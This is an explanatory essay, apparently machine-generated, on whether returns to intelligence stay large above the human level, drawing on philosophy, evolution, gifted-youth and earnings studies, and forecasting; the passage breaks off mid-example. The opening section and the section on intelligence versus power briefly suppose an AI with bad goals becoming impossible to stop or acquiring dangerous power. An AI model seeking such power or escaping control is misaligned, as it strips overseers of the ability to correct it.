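# Returns to intelligence beyond the human level: the evidence, its measurement and what it means for AI strategy

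## What does it mean to say that returns to intelligence stay large beyond the human level?

Returns to intelligence are how much more an agent can achieve when its intelligence rises and its other resources stay the same. People who build and study AI disagree about how large those returns are above the human level. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) considers it unlikely that AI would plateau at or near human intelligence, at least if collectives and organisations of AIs are counted, though even a far more intelligent system would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls fears of an all-powerful superintelligence exaggerated, because extra reasoning has diminishing returns in real-world domains and cannot remove all uncertainty. If the returns stay large, a developer a few months ahead of its rivals might be able to overpower them, and a system with bad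 goals could be impossible to stop. If they fall off early, AI may still transform medicine and the economy, but laboratories, courts and factories will limit how quickly this happens, and people will have longer to notice their mistakes.

The belief that returns stay large has two parts: that intelligence beyond the human level makes an agent much more able to steer the world, and that building a system that intelligent is practical. Someone can accept either part alone. One person may think that a mind far above ours could do astonishing things, but that nobody will find a way to build it. Another may expect machines smarter than any Nobel laureate within a few years, but doubt that they will get much done faster than the world's laboratories and regulators allow. The belief is only about what an AI could do, and an AI might not do something it could because its owners forbid it or because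 it conflicts with the AI's own goals.

### From Good's machine to Amodei's air force

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, it could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. It would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*). In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) named the assumption this argument depends on the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion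 Microeconomics*, treated the question as an investment problem and asked what returns an AI gets when it reinvests cognitive work in better cognition. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) classified the forms a superhuman mind could take and the speeds at which one might arrive.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed talking about the "marginal returns to intelligence". In economics, marginal returns are the extra result from one more unit of an input, and they diminish when each further unit adds less than the last. Amodei's example is an air force, which gains little from more pilots once it runs out of planes. The planes are then the bottleneck. For AI, a bottleneck is an input other than intelligence, such as experiment time or data, that limits the result when intelligence is plentiful.

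Returns to intelligence can diminish and still be large, just as an airline's hundredth pilot may add less than its tenth and still be well worth the salary. Almost everyone in this debate expects the returns to diminish at some point, but they disagree about where the decline starts and how steep it is.

### How high the bar is

Much of the confusion comes from people defining "human level" and "superintelligence" differently. For Chalmers, human-level AI is as intelligent as an average human. A more useful standard here is the performance of the best human experts at a task, since an AI that beats only average people has not yet exceeded what humans can already do. Comparisons with average people or with teams need to be labelled as such. The average is also hard to measure. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) warns that large international school tests such as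 PISA underrepresent the world's variation in education, which can inflate or distort claims of "human-level" capability based on them.

People who say they expect superintelligence may mean very different things. For Bostrom, it is roughly an intellect that greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly all fields, through speed, numbers or quality of thought. Chalmers's definition is stricter and requires a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" consists of millions of copies of one model, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He repeated that definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) as the level of AI that raises civilisational concerns.

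### Three relations that are easy to confuse

Arguments about returns conflate at least three curves. The first relates compute, the amount of calculation that goes into an AI, to capability. David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance.

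A different curve relates AI capability to further improvements in AI. In this process, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that makes the next AI systems more capable. Chalmers gives a simple example of how it could fail, in which a 10 percent gain in intelligence yields a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Compounded, these gains never exceed about 21 percent, however many generations follow. Economists often summarise this curve with the software returns parameter, *r*, the number of times AI software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The curve matters most for takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far above it. According to Thorstad, Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, and moderate if it lasts months or years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*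 (2026) points out that an explosion might saturate well below the limits of intelligence, for instance at whatever level the resources of one solar system can support.

"Returns to intelligence" properly refers to how effects in the world grow with capability. This relationship determines whether a lead in AI amounts to a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others. Thorstad's survey bears on it only indirectly. If each step in capability takes ten times the compute of the last, we still have to find out how much effect each step has in the world.

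Capability can rise steeply with compute while its effects stay flat. A hypothetical laboratory has ten scientists and one microscope. Each scientist needs ten days to design an experiment, so together they design one a day, which is also as many as the microscope can run. The laboratory then hands the design work to an AI that starts at one design a day and produces ten times as many each time the computing budget doubles. After three doublings, the AI produces a thousand designs a day, but the laboratory still runs only one experiment a day because it has only one microscope.

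The line is flat only if the thousandth design is no better than the first. Suppose one run in twenty used to teach the scientists something, which makes about 18 useful results a year. If the AI can pick the best of its thousand designs, so that one run in four is useful, the same microscope produces about 91. The maximum is 365, twenty times the original number, unless somebody builds a second microscope, which an intelligent agent could also help design. Amodei expects roughly this sequence in the real world: other inputs heavily limit what intelligence can achieve at first, and over time intelligent agents find ways around many of them.

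Chalmers separates the last two curves in a formal version of the argument. In it, *G* is a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and *H* is a capacity people care about, such as the ability to do science. For *G* to explode, any increase in *G* must bring at least a proportional increase in the ability to create systems with *G*. The condition on *H* is much weaker. For any level of *H*, some level of *G* must guarantee it. This allows *H* to grow as slowly as the logarithm of *G*, in which case doubling *H* requires squaring *G*. An explosion in programming ability could therefore bring very poor returns in science. The laboratory with one microscope fails even the weaker condition, because no amount of *G* will let it do two runs a day.

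Other tasks are at the opposite extreme because skill compounds in them. *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, describes a hypothetical programmer whose plan has twice as many steps as it needs and who takes twice as long over each step, so the project takes four times as long. With five layers of planning instead of two, the same twofold weakness at each layer would make the project take 32 times as long. On this model, a modest edge in ability makes a large difference on long, difficult and novel projects, but none on an assembly line, where the worker can't go faster than the line.

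### Speed, numbers and quality

"More intelligence" can mean several things. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter on forms of superintelligence, summarises three. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot, and it need not be faster than we are.

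The returns can differ between speed, numbers and quality. The guide gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel find it only a little sooner than one, unless they divide the work cleverly. It is not obvious what ten times the quality would mean. Numbers help most where a task splits into independent pieces, but group members also have to communicate, so the guide suggests that a fast mind can do whatever a comparable group can do, at least as well. In the one-microscope laboratory, speed and numbers help only as far as they improve the choice of the next experiment. Bostrom expects the three forms to converge eventually, since any of them could build the others, but that may be a long way off for someone comparing what each can do this year.

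On this reading, Amodei's country of geniuses is mostly a claim about how fast and how numerous the AIs are, and their thinking need only be slightly better than a human's. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers does not count a system as more intelligent merely because it runs faster. One can therefore believe that Amodei's geniuses would transform biology without believing much about minds that think far better than ours. This is partly why people dispute whether Amodei believes in large returns.

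Copies also need chips, so "other resources stay the same" is not strictly true when copies are added. It is sensible to count the chips as part of the intelligence and hold the other resources fixed, such as laboratories, raw materials and legal permissions.

### Why "ten times smarter" has no meaning yet

Intelligence has no natural unit. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies the standard classification of measurement scales to AI. An ordinal scale only ranks things, so any rescaling that preserves the ranking is equally valid. An interval scale, such as Celsius, has meaningful differences but an arbitrary zero. "Ten times as much" makes sense only on a ratio scale, such as kelvin or metres, which has a true zero. Ability scores from the usual statistical models of test results are on interval scales at best, and IQ has no true zero either, so an IQ of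 140 does not mean twice the intelligence of an IQ of 70.

Thorstad uses transistor counts to show the problem with ignoring this. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in those fifty years. Thorstad argues that anyone who claims this must explain what "intelligent" means here and why more of it should bring great power.

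The trouble cuts against sceptics as well. Chess players have a rating system, Elo, in which a fixed gap in points always means the same expected score, and a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Here is one program improving steadily against an opponent who stays the same:

| Lead in Elo points | Odds of winning | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
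| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The player's rating rises linearly and its odds of winning rise exponentially, but its expected score barely rises after the third row. Thorstad treats linear gains in rating from exponential growth in compute as a poor return, yet the same gains are exponential when measured in odds. Which measure matters depends on what the player needs. In a single game, the last 400 points add less than one percentage point to the expected score. For a player who must win a thousand games in a row, leaving draws aside, raising the chance of winning each game from 99 to 99.9 percent raises the chance of winning them all from practically zero to about 37 percent. Chalmers concedes that for any measure of intelligence on which the explosion argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure on which it fails, so the argument is interesting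 only for measures that fit our intuitions about intelligence reasonably well.

One reply is that all units start as conventions. People first defined the metre as a fraction of the distance from the pole to the equator, and *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* finds no objection in principle to doing something similar for cognitive abilities. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) attempts this with scales on which zero means that a task makes no demand on the ability, though its rubrics still consist of ordered levels from 0 to 5. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) rates the difficulty of sequence puzzles by how compactly a reference language model can describe them. It proposes checking whether changing the reference model multiplies every score by the same factor, as changing from kelvin to rankine does and as a true ratio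 scale requires. The weaker of its reference models could not rate many of the hardest items, which suggests that instruments no more capable than humans may struggle to measure minds far above the human level.

Another approach is to define intelligence by what it achieves. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) discusses the best-known formula, from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which scores an agent π by adding up its performance *V* in every environment μ, each with a weight *w*:

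Υ(π) = Σ *w*<sub>μ</sub> *V*<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

An agent that ranks first when chess-like environments get most of the weight may rank below another when courtrooms do. Yudkowsky's working definition, which starts from the power to steer the future towards outcomes the agent prefers, raises another problem. If intelligence is that power, then more intelligence brings more power by definition, and measuring the returns would teach us nothing. The claim that returns stay large has content only if we measure intelligence separately from its effects.

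Economists avoid part of the problem by working with ratios. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the level of AI technology "has no natural units", so data can determine some of the model's parameters only up to a common scale. Dividing one parameter by another cancels the scale, and the resulting ratios determine whether growth in the model becomes explosive. This works for the curve from capability to better AI. For effects in the world, it is best to use measures that already have units.

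In games, the natural measure is how many pieces or moves the stronger player can give away and still win. In forecasting, it is the reduction in error. The Brier score measures error as the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes, so a forecast of 70 percent for something that happens scores 0.09. Some of that error is irreducible, meaning that no forecaster could remove it with the information available. On a fair coin, the best possible forecaster averages 0.25, the same as someone who always answers 50 percent. In science, the measure is research time saved. If a cure takes ten years to develop, and six of those are spent waiting for cells to grow and patients to respond, an AI that removes all the thinking time saves four years. To save more, it has to find an experiment that needs less waiting.

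## Do differences between species and between people suggest that more intelligence buys much more?

Two comparisons that involve no machines supply the best-known arguments for large returns. One compares humans with other apes, and the other compares people with each other. The species argument goes like this:

1. Humans and the other great apes are close relatives with similar brains, although human brains are about three times larger.
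2. Humans have vastly more power over the world than other apes.
3. The difference in intelligence explains most of the difference in power.
4. So a modest biological change brought an enormous gain in power.
5. There is no obvious reason why such gains should end at exactly the human level.
6. So another step of similar size would probably bring another enormous gain.

The variation argument starts from people instead:

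1. Healthy adult brains have nearly the same size, energy budget and design.
2. People nevertheless differ widely in what their minds can do, so small differences between brains can have large effects.
3. If the best human minds were close to the limit, extra ability would make little difference among the very able.
4. Extra ability makes a large difference even among the very able.
5. So the limit is probably far off.

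### What made humans powerful

Yudkowsky cites human evolution as evidence against the view that each further gain in intelligence takes exponentially more effort than the last. On that view, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken far longer than the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but it did not. In round numbers, *Australopithecus* appeared four million years ago with a brain of about 450 cubic centimetres. *Homo erectus* appeared two million years ago and reached about 900, and *Homo sapiens* appeared 300,000 years ago with about 1,350, so each increase of about 450 cubic centimetres took roughly two million years.

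Yudkowsky calls this short version "incredibly oversimplified". The argument is decent evidence that evolution could keep enlarging brains at a steady pace, but weaker evidence about what the larger brains achieved. *Homo sapiens* spent more than nine tenths of its history foraging in small bands. Farming, writing, engines and rockets came in the last 12,000 years or so, without the brain growing. Yudkowsky accepts this and takes it as a reason to expect more from AI. He argues that people developed agriculture, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, so a system that can improve its own hardware and algorithms should advance even faster.

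The rival explanation is culture. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans owe their dominance to knowledge that accumulated over many generations, much of which no individual could have worked out alone. One of his examples is the expedition of Burke and Wills, who ran out of supplies in the Australian interior in 1861 and lived on nardoo, a fern that is harmful unless prepared properly. Local people knew how to prepare it. The explorers had brains just as large but lacked this knowledge, and they wasted away while eating plenty of nardoo.

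Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested a version of this explanation in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. Children too young for school should beat apes at every kind of problem if humans simply have more general intelligence, but only at social problems if humans have a special talent for learning from others. The researchers gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tasks included tracking hidden rewards, comparing quantities and using tools. The social tasks included copying a solution, following someone's gaze and working out what a person was trying to do.

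| Share of trials correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |

Children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, although chimpanzees were far better at the task that used a stick. The largest gap was in copying, the skill that lets one generation pass its techniques to the next.

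However, the chimpanzees were ten years old on average and the children were toddlers. Adult humans reason about the physical world far better than any chimpanzee, and the experiment can't show how much of that later growth comes from culture and how much from the brain maturing. The children also did better at some physical tasks, such as using a noise to work out where a reward was hidden (85 percent against 61 percent for chimpanzees). Herrmann and colleagues concede that the distinctively human ability may therefore be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts, and that ability would be much closer to general intelligence.

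The cultural account weakens step 3 of the species argument, but intelligence still matters. Learning from others is itself a mental ability, and chimpanzees have too little of it to use a library, so a modest change in the mind still lay behind the great change in power. But that change may have worked by taking our ancestors past a threshold, where each generation adds more knowledge than it loses. Past that point, knowledge accumulates, and power can grow for thousands of years while the brain stays the same. *Homo erectus* fits this reading. It had a brain about twice the size of an ape's, but Herrmann and colleagues see few signs of elaborate cultural differences between its groups, and it never came close to dominating the planet.

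A species can cross that threshold only once. AI systems that learn from human writing start with much of what humanity has accumulated, so they cannot gain from crossing it again. Step 6 therefore depends on another threshold above the human level. One candidate is that copies of an AI could share what any of them learns almost immediately, whereas people take years to teach each other. This advantage would come from having many copies rather than from the quality of each copy's intelligence.

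### Did evolution stop because the benefits ran out?

A sceptic can also use the fossil record to argue that the benefits of intelligence may have run out at about the level we have now. If intelligence made our ancestors so successful, natural selection should have kept increasing it for as long as it was useful, but human brains have not grown much in the last 300,000 years.

The usual reply is that selection stops when a trait's disadvantages catch up with its benefits, which can happen while the benefits are still large. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. Suppose a slightly larger brain saves two more children in every hundred from starvation but kills two more at birth. Selection then doesn't favour the larger brain, although every child who survives is better off for having it. Computers don't have to fit through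 a birth canal, and they can draw megawatts, while a brain runs on about 20 watts. Engineers can also replace neurons with something faster, which evolution could not do. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while chips switch billions of times a second. These constraints on the brain come from having a body, and are separate from any limits that would apply to all minds.

Selection also favors having more surviving offspring, which is not the same as having more power over the world. Someone who invents a better spear shares the benefit with the whole band, including those whose brains use fewer calories. Language may have made high intelligence much more valuable only in the last hundred thousand years or so, which would have given evolution little time to respond.

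I think the reply is mostly right, but the objection still has some force. Selection had already favoured larger brains even though they made birth dangerous and needed a huge amount of food. If a further increase had multiplied a forager's chances of survival, that benefit should have outweighed somewhat greater danger and food needs too. It apparently did not, which is modest evidence that foragers had little use for more intelligence. This is much weaker evidence about the value of more intelligence in a world with laboratories, computers and financial markets, where there are far more problems to use it on.

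### Ability within the top 1 percent

Many people believe that intelligence stops mattering above an IQ of about 120. If they are right, step 4 of the variation argument is false. Ordinary tests cannot settle this, because the most able people all score close to the maximum. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley started at Johns Hopkins University in 1971, solved this problem by giving children under 13 a harder test, the SAT, which is an American university entrance exam. The study's five cohorts total more than 6,000 people (Lubinski, Webb and colleagues, 2001).

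Lubinski and Benbow (2021), in *Intellectual Precocity*, divided over 2,300 participants, all in the top 1 percent of ability, into quarters by their childhood scores. More than 25 years later, the top quarter had achieved considerably more than the bottom quarter. RIOT IQ's *Is very high intelligence more beneficial than moderately high intelligence*, a page from a company that sells an intelligence test, gives odds ratios of 3.56 for doctorates, 3.01 for patents, 2.31 for incomes in the top 5 percent and 4.55 to 4.97 for publications, but wrongly describes them as "times more likely". The top quarter was actually 2.75 times as likely to have a patent, at 13.2 percent compared with 4.8 percent. The rate in the general population is about 1 percent.

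It is less clear whether the gains continue at even higher levels of ability. Lubinski and colleagues followed 320 people who scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematical or verbal reasoning. They pursued doctorates at over 50 times the usual rate, and eventually 44 percent earned one and 15 percent had a patent. In a similar group of 259 from a Duke University programme, 37 percent earned a doctorate and 9 percent had a patent. These patent rates are not clearly higher than the 13.2 percent in the top quarter of the top 1 percent. This might mean that the gains level off, or it might reflect how the researchers chose the groups, since people with exceptional verbal ability may have little interest in patents.

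High ability was also far from sufficient. Researchers followed 563 participants in the top 1 percent to age 48, and only 160 of them had a patent or a refereed publication.

Schooling may explain part of the advantage. A reader commenting on Stewart-Williams's *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis* relays an objection from the writer Erik Hoel: in one of these follow-ups, 95 percent of participants had skipped ahead at school in some way. This makes it hard to compare them with the general population, but matters less for comparisons between quarters of the top 1 percent, unless the top quarter received much more of this help. Lubinski and Benbow report similar differences after allowing for education level and university standing.

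*Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (Brown, Wai and Chabris, 2021) provides the best evidence for ordinary ranges of ability, using data on 48,558 people in four representative American and British cohorts. Higher ability in youth went with better results in most areas of education, work, health and social life, and the study found no threshold above which it stopped helping. A straight line explained between 0.2 and 25.6 percent of the variation, depending on the outcome, and allowing the relationship to curve explained on average only another 0.1 percent.

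A few outcomes do have a curved relationship with cognitive ability. *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability* reports that people of average ability have the most debt, and people with low or high ability have less. Savings rise steeply with ability, but that curve is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for income.

Some psychologists have proposed a threshold for creativity. Wai and Brown (2021), in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, find that support for it comes mainly from small studies, which place the threshold at different levels. Several larger studies find no threshold. However, the link between intelligence and creative achievement is weak. For science, Wai and Brown cite a correlation of 0.19, so differences in intelligence account for about 4 percent of the differences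 in achievement.

### Top earners and chief executives

People can also influence the world by controlling money and organisations, but intelligence seems to matter less for that than for inventing things.

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) matched the earnings of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on a compulsory military test. Ability and pay were strongly related overall, but average ability levelled off above €60,000 a year, at about one standard deviation above the mean, or an IQ of roughly 115. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than those just below them in pay.

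This does not show that extra ability stops raising pay, because the Swedish study measured how able high earners are, whereas the argument about returns depends on how much able people earn. A hypothetical city has 100 brilliant people and 10,000 fairly able ones. If one in ten of the brilliant and one in a hundred of the fairly able reach the top pay bracket, it contains 10 brilliant people and 100 fairly able ones. Most top earners are then only fairly able, even though a brilliant person is ten times as likely to become one. Oikofuge's blog post *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains the Swedish result with a similar model by Denrell and Liu, in which early luck makes later success more likely and the most successful can end up less skilled on average than the moderately successful.

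The plateau may also be peculiar to Sweden. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö 2023), a preliminary draft, found no plateau in similar Finnish military data with full earnings records for 336,000 men. Average ability rose faster towards the top of the pay scale, and average pay rose faster towards the top of the ability scale. Terviö considers differences in tax rules and in how seriously the men took the test, but cannot explain why the two countries differ. The draft also cites Finnish patent records, in which about 7 percent of men with the highest score on a visual reasoning test are inventors, compared with less than 1 percent of men below the median.

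Chief executives are perhaps the people in these data with the most influence on the world. *Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) examined military test results for 1.3 million Swedish men, 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. The median head of a large company, one with assets of at least $1.3 billion, had scored higher at 18 than 83 percent of men in cognitive ability, which is good but not exceptional. The median head also outranked 92 percent of men in an interview rating of traits such as initiative and emotional stability, and 74 percent in height. A centimetre of height predicted becoming a chief executive about as strongly as 0.9 IQ points did.

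These executives earned about 12 times as much as men outside the high-skill professions in the comparison. After adjusting for cognitive ability, interview rating and height, Adams and colleagues still found that the executives earned 9.7 times as much. More than 60,000 men had a better combination of the three traits than the median large-company executive. Among the executives themselves, pay kept rising with cognitive ability, with no sign that very high intelligence was a handicap. But the three traits together explained only about 9 percent of the variation in their pay.

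How much this counts against large returns depends partly on what "intelligence" includes. If it means performance on reasoning tests, it is one of several things that contribute to power, and its contribution is modest. If it also includes judging and persuading people, the interview rating measures some of it too, and a superhuman AI might be much better at those skills as well.

### Causes, ranks and short stretches of a curve

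These studies all report correlations. Adams and colleagues cite research that attributes 66 to 93 percent of the variation in the three traits to genes and surroundings that brothers share, so a prosperous, stable family might raise both a boy's test score and his later income. Able people also attract better teachers, richer employers and more capable colleagues. A person's career therefore doesn't show what extra intelligence achieves on its own.

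Measures based on rank create a different problem, because they show who wins but not how much the winner adds. If everyone's ability doubled overnight, 5 percent of people would still have incomes in the top 5 percent, and the same number would hold university chairs. Pay can also exaggerate small differences in ability. An executive who makes a company one tenth of a percent more valuable adds $1 million at a company worth $1 billion and $100 million at one worth $100 billion, so large companies have reason to pay much more for a slightly better executive. Pay can understate ability too, because a scientist whose discovery saves millions of lives usually receives very little of its value.

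The most serious difficulty is extrapolating beyond human intelligence. If scores follow the usual bell curve, only about 65 of the 48,558 people in the cohorts that Brown, Wai and Chabris studied scored more than three standard deviations above average. Almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough range, so the nearly straight line in these cohorts is consistent both with returns that keep growing far above the human level and with returns that fade soon after it. A different IQ scale would also bend the line.

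The variation argument has another weakness. Some of the differences between people probably come from slightly harmful mutations, which everyone carries in different numbers. The most able people may therefore be those whose brains have the fewest faults. If so, the spread of human ability mostly reflects how far people fall short of a good human brain, and is weak evidence about how much improvement is possible beyond that. Sprinters also differ widely in speed even though their legs share a design, and the fastest may be close to the limit for human legs. Cars can go faster, but differences between runners are no guide to how much faster.

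## Why might the gains fall off soon after the human level?

By the middle of 2026, AI systems had overtaken human experts at many mental tasks, yet most people still commuted to the same jobs. The economist Noah Smith, in a 2026 essay on the blog Noahpinion, considers two explanations. One is that bottlenecks outside the AI, such as regulation, are holding back its effects. The other is that extra intelligence stops being useful not far above the human level. Either would explain the lack of upheaval that Smith describes, so we can't use it to decide between them. People who favour the second explanation have to argue from what thinking is, or from what the world is like.

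### Is human thinking already close to perfect?

In March 2026 the AI researcher François Chollet argued, in posts that Smith quotes, that intelligence is a conversion ratio and that people are wrong to picture it as a quantity like height, which can always increase. The ratio measures how efficiently a learner turns experience into the ability to handle new situations, so a more intelligent learner needs fewer examples to become equally good at something. Such a ratio has an upper bound, as an engine's efficiency does. Chollet compares raising intelligence to polishing a ball to make it rounder, which changes very little once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere.

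Suppose a person needs ten examples to learn a new kind of puzzle, and no possible learner could manage with fewer than eight. The best possible machine would then save only two examples. If the minimum were one example, it would save nine. So how close people are to the bound matters more than whether a bound exists, and Chollet accepts that individuals have not quite reached it.

The main evidence that people are close to the best possible learner comes from ARC, a set of abstract puzzles that Chollet designed to test how well someone generalises from a few examples. Alex Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* gives a human score of about 85 percent and describes AI systems as well behind, but the best systems have since passed 85 percent, even on a later version of the test. These systems trained on far more data than any person ever sees, so their scores don't show that they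 learn more efficiently than we do. People's earlier lead over AI systems also didn't show how close people are to the best possible learner.

Smith had suggested something similar to Chollet's bound a year earlier. Smith wrote that talking to the mathematician Terence Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao would sound like any fairly smart person when discussing where to get lunch. This may reflect a limit of the task rather than of intelligence, since the perfect restaurant is not much better than a good one.

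Chollet grants that machines will have other advantages, such as speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but thinks people can get most of these from external tools. Towell replies that a notebook stores things without helping anyone relate them to each other. On Towell's figures, a person can consider about seven items at once. Someone with 500 measurements in a notebook can look up any of them, but still has to think about them in small groups. There are about 1.5 quadrillion possible groups of seven, and some patterns don't show up in any small group. If a lamp lights whenever an odd number of 20 switches are up, and the switches are set at random, someone who knows the positions of 19 of them can guess whether the lamp is lit no better than chance.

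However, anyone who guesses the lamp's rule can count the switches one at a time, without holding all 20 in mind. Notebooks are enough when a complicated pattern has a short description that somebody can find. Towell's best example of a pattern without one is protein folding, in which the parts of a long molecule all affect each other at once. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) reports that prediction accuracy had stalled at around 40 percent before Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90 percent. Chollet could answer that AlphaFold is itself an external tool that people built and now use. But believers in large returns expect AI to be exactly this kind of tool, one that solves problems its users cannot, so counting AlphaFold as part of human ability does not make the returns small.

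Towell also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, which holds that no learning method is best for every possible problem. Human minds suit the problems our ancestors faced, such as keeping track of a handful of companions, so they may be near the limit on those problems and far from it on others. The theorem alone can't establish this, because it covers all possible problems, including ones with no pattern to find, and the problems we care about might be ones that people handle well. AlphaFold is better evidence that people don't handle some of them well.

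### Errors that no forecaster can remove

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the nature of most real tasks limits what greater intelligence can achieve. They think there are relatively few real tasks in which AI can far outperform people, as it does in chess. In many others, they argue, irreducible error is high and people are already close to it. Their two examples are forecasting geopolitical events such as elections and persuading people to act against their own interests. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better at either than trained people, particularly teams of people with simple software. They admit it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience.

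A forecaster's track record doesn't show how much of the error could have been removed. A hypothetical forecaster who says 70 percent on each of 300 questions, and sees 210 of the events happen, has a Brier score of 0.21. Perhaps the available information supported nothing better, and 0.21 is the limit. Or perhaps a better forecaster could have picked out 200 questions and given them 95 percent, with 190 of those events happening, and given the other 100 questions 20 percent, with 20 of those happening. That forecaster would score 0.085, so more than half of the original error was removable. The original forecaster's record is the same in both cases, so nobody can tell which is true until someone does better.

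Nobody has yet measured how close people are to the limit of forecasting accuracy. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) accepts that some error is irreducible but finds no reason to think the limit is at the human level. In 1980, professional pundits would have seemed the best possible forecasters. The psychologist Philip Tetlock later identified "superforecasters" who outperformed the previous best, and the forecasting site Metaculus developed ways of weighting many people's predictions that outperformed individuals. Evolution also did not select people for forecasting accuracy as measured by Brier scores, so it would be a coincidence if our ancestors had reached the best possible score.

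This history shows that earlier guesses about the limit would have been wrong, but people keep breaking records even as a field approaches its limit, by shrinking margins. The AI Futures Project concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well and that forecasting may have little room left for improvement. Contests between AI systems and skilled forecasters can test the prediction directly.

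*AI is Not Normal Technology* points to protein folding and theorem proving as tasks where people had hit a limit that was "just a human" one. Both are quite unlike predicting an election, because they have very little irreducible error. A protein's sequence largely fixes its shape, and a proof either works or doesn't. The two examples still count against Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation of chess, which attributes the machines' advantage to speed, a factor they consider irrelevant in most areas. Biologists had decades to work on protein folding, so a lack of time was not what held them back.

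### Intelligence or power?

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to talk about power, the ability to modify one's environment, rather than intelligence. People today have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use AI.

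Magnus Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* similarly treats human ingenuity as one component of a vast system of tools that builds the next tools. In another essay, he imagines everyone waking up tomorrow with an IQ of 200. Their cars would be no faster and their energy supply no larger. They could improve their technology sooner, but he estimates that most machines that produce or use energy already run at 15 to 40 percent of the maximum efficiency physics allows, so their efficiency could double only once or twice more.

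That limit constrains engines much more than it constrains what people can do with the energy they have, because a factory uses about as much electricity to make a useless drug as to make a cure.

The claim about people with AI has a different weakness. A person with an AI can always follow its recommendations, so the pair does worse than the AI alone only if the person gets in the way. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that this makes the claim true by construction, since any improvement in the AI also counts as an improvement in the pair. In chess, people once argued that a human with a computer would stay ahead of the strongest computer, but the human partner eventually had nothing to add. Even Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the human in such a team can hardly do better than defer to the computer.

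Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also doesn't imply that the returns to intelligence are small. If AI makes its users far more powerful, the returns are large and go to those users. They expect AI capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely. Their disagreement with the AI Futures Project is about control, and they are more optimistic because they think people can stop capable systems from acquiring dangerous power of their own.

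### When small errors keep doubling

Chaos is the best reason to doubt that more data and more thought could eventually remove any error. In a chaotic system, small errors in measuring the present grow until a forecast is worthless, even when the system follows exact laws. Smith quotes Clifford Sosin, who thinks that most of what matters in the universe is the behaviour of complex systems, and that a smarter reasoner fills the gaps between known facts without producing new ones.

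Take a made-up weather system in which errors double every day, and suppose a forecast becomes useless once it is wrong by 6.4 degrees. If the first measurement is off by *e* degrees, the forecast lasts log₂(6.4/*e*) days:

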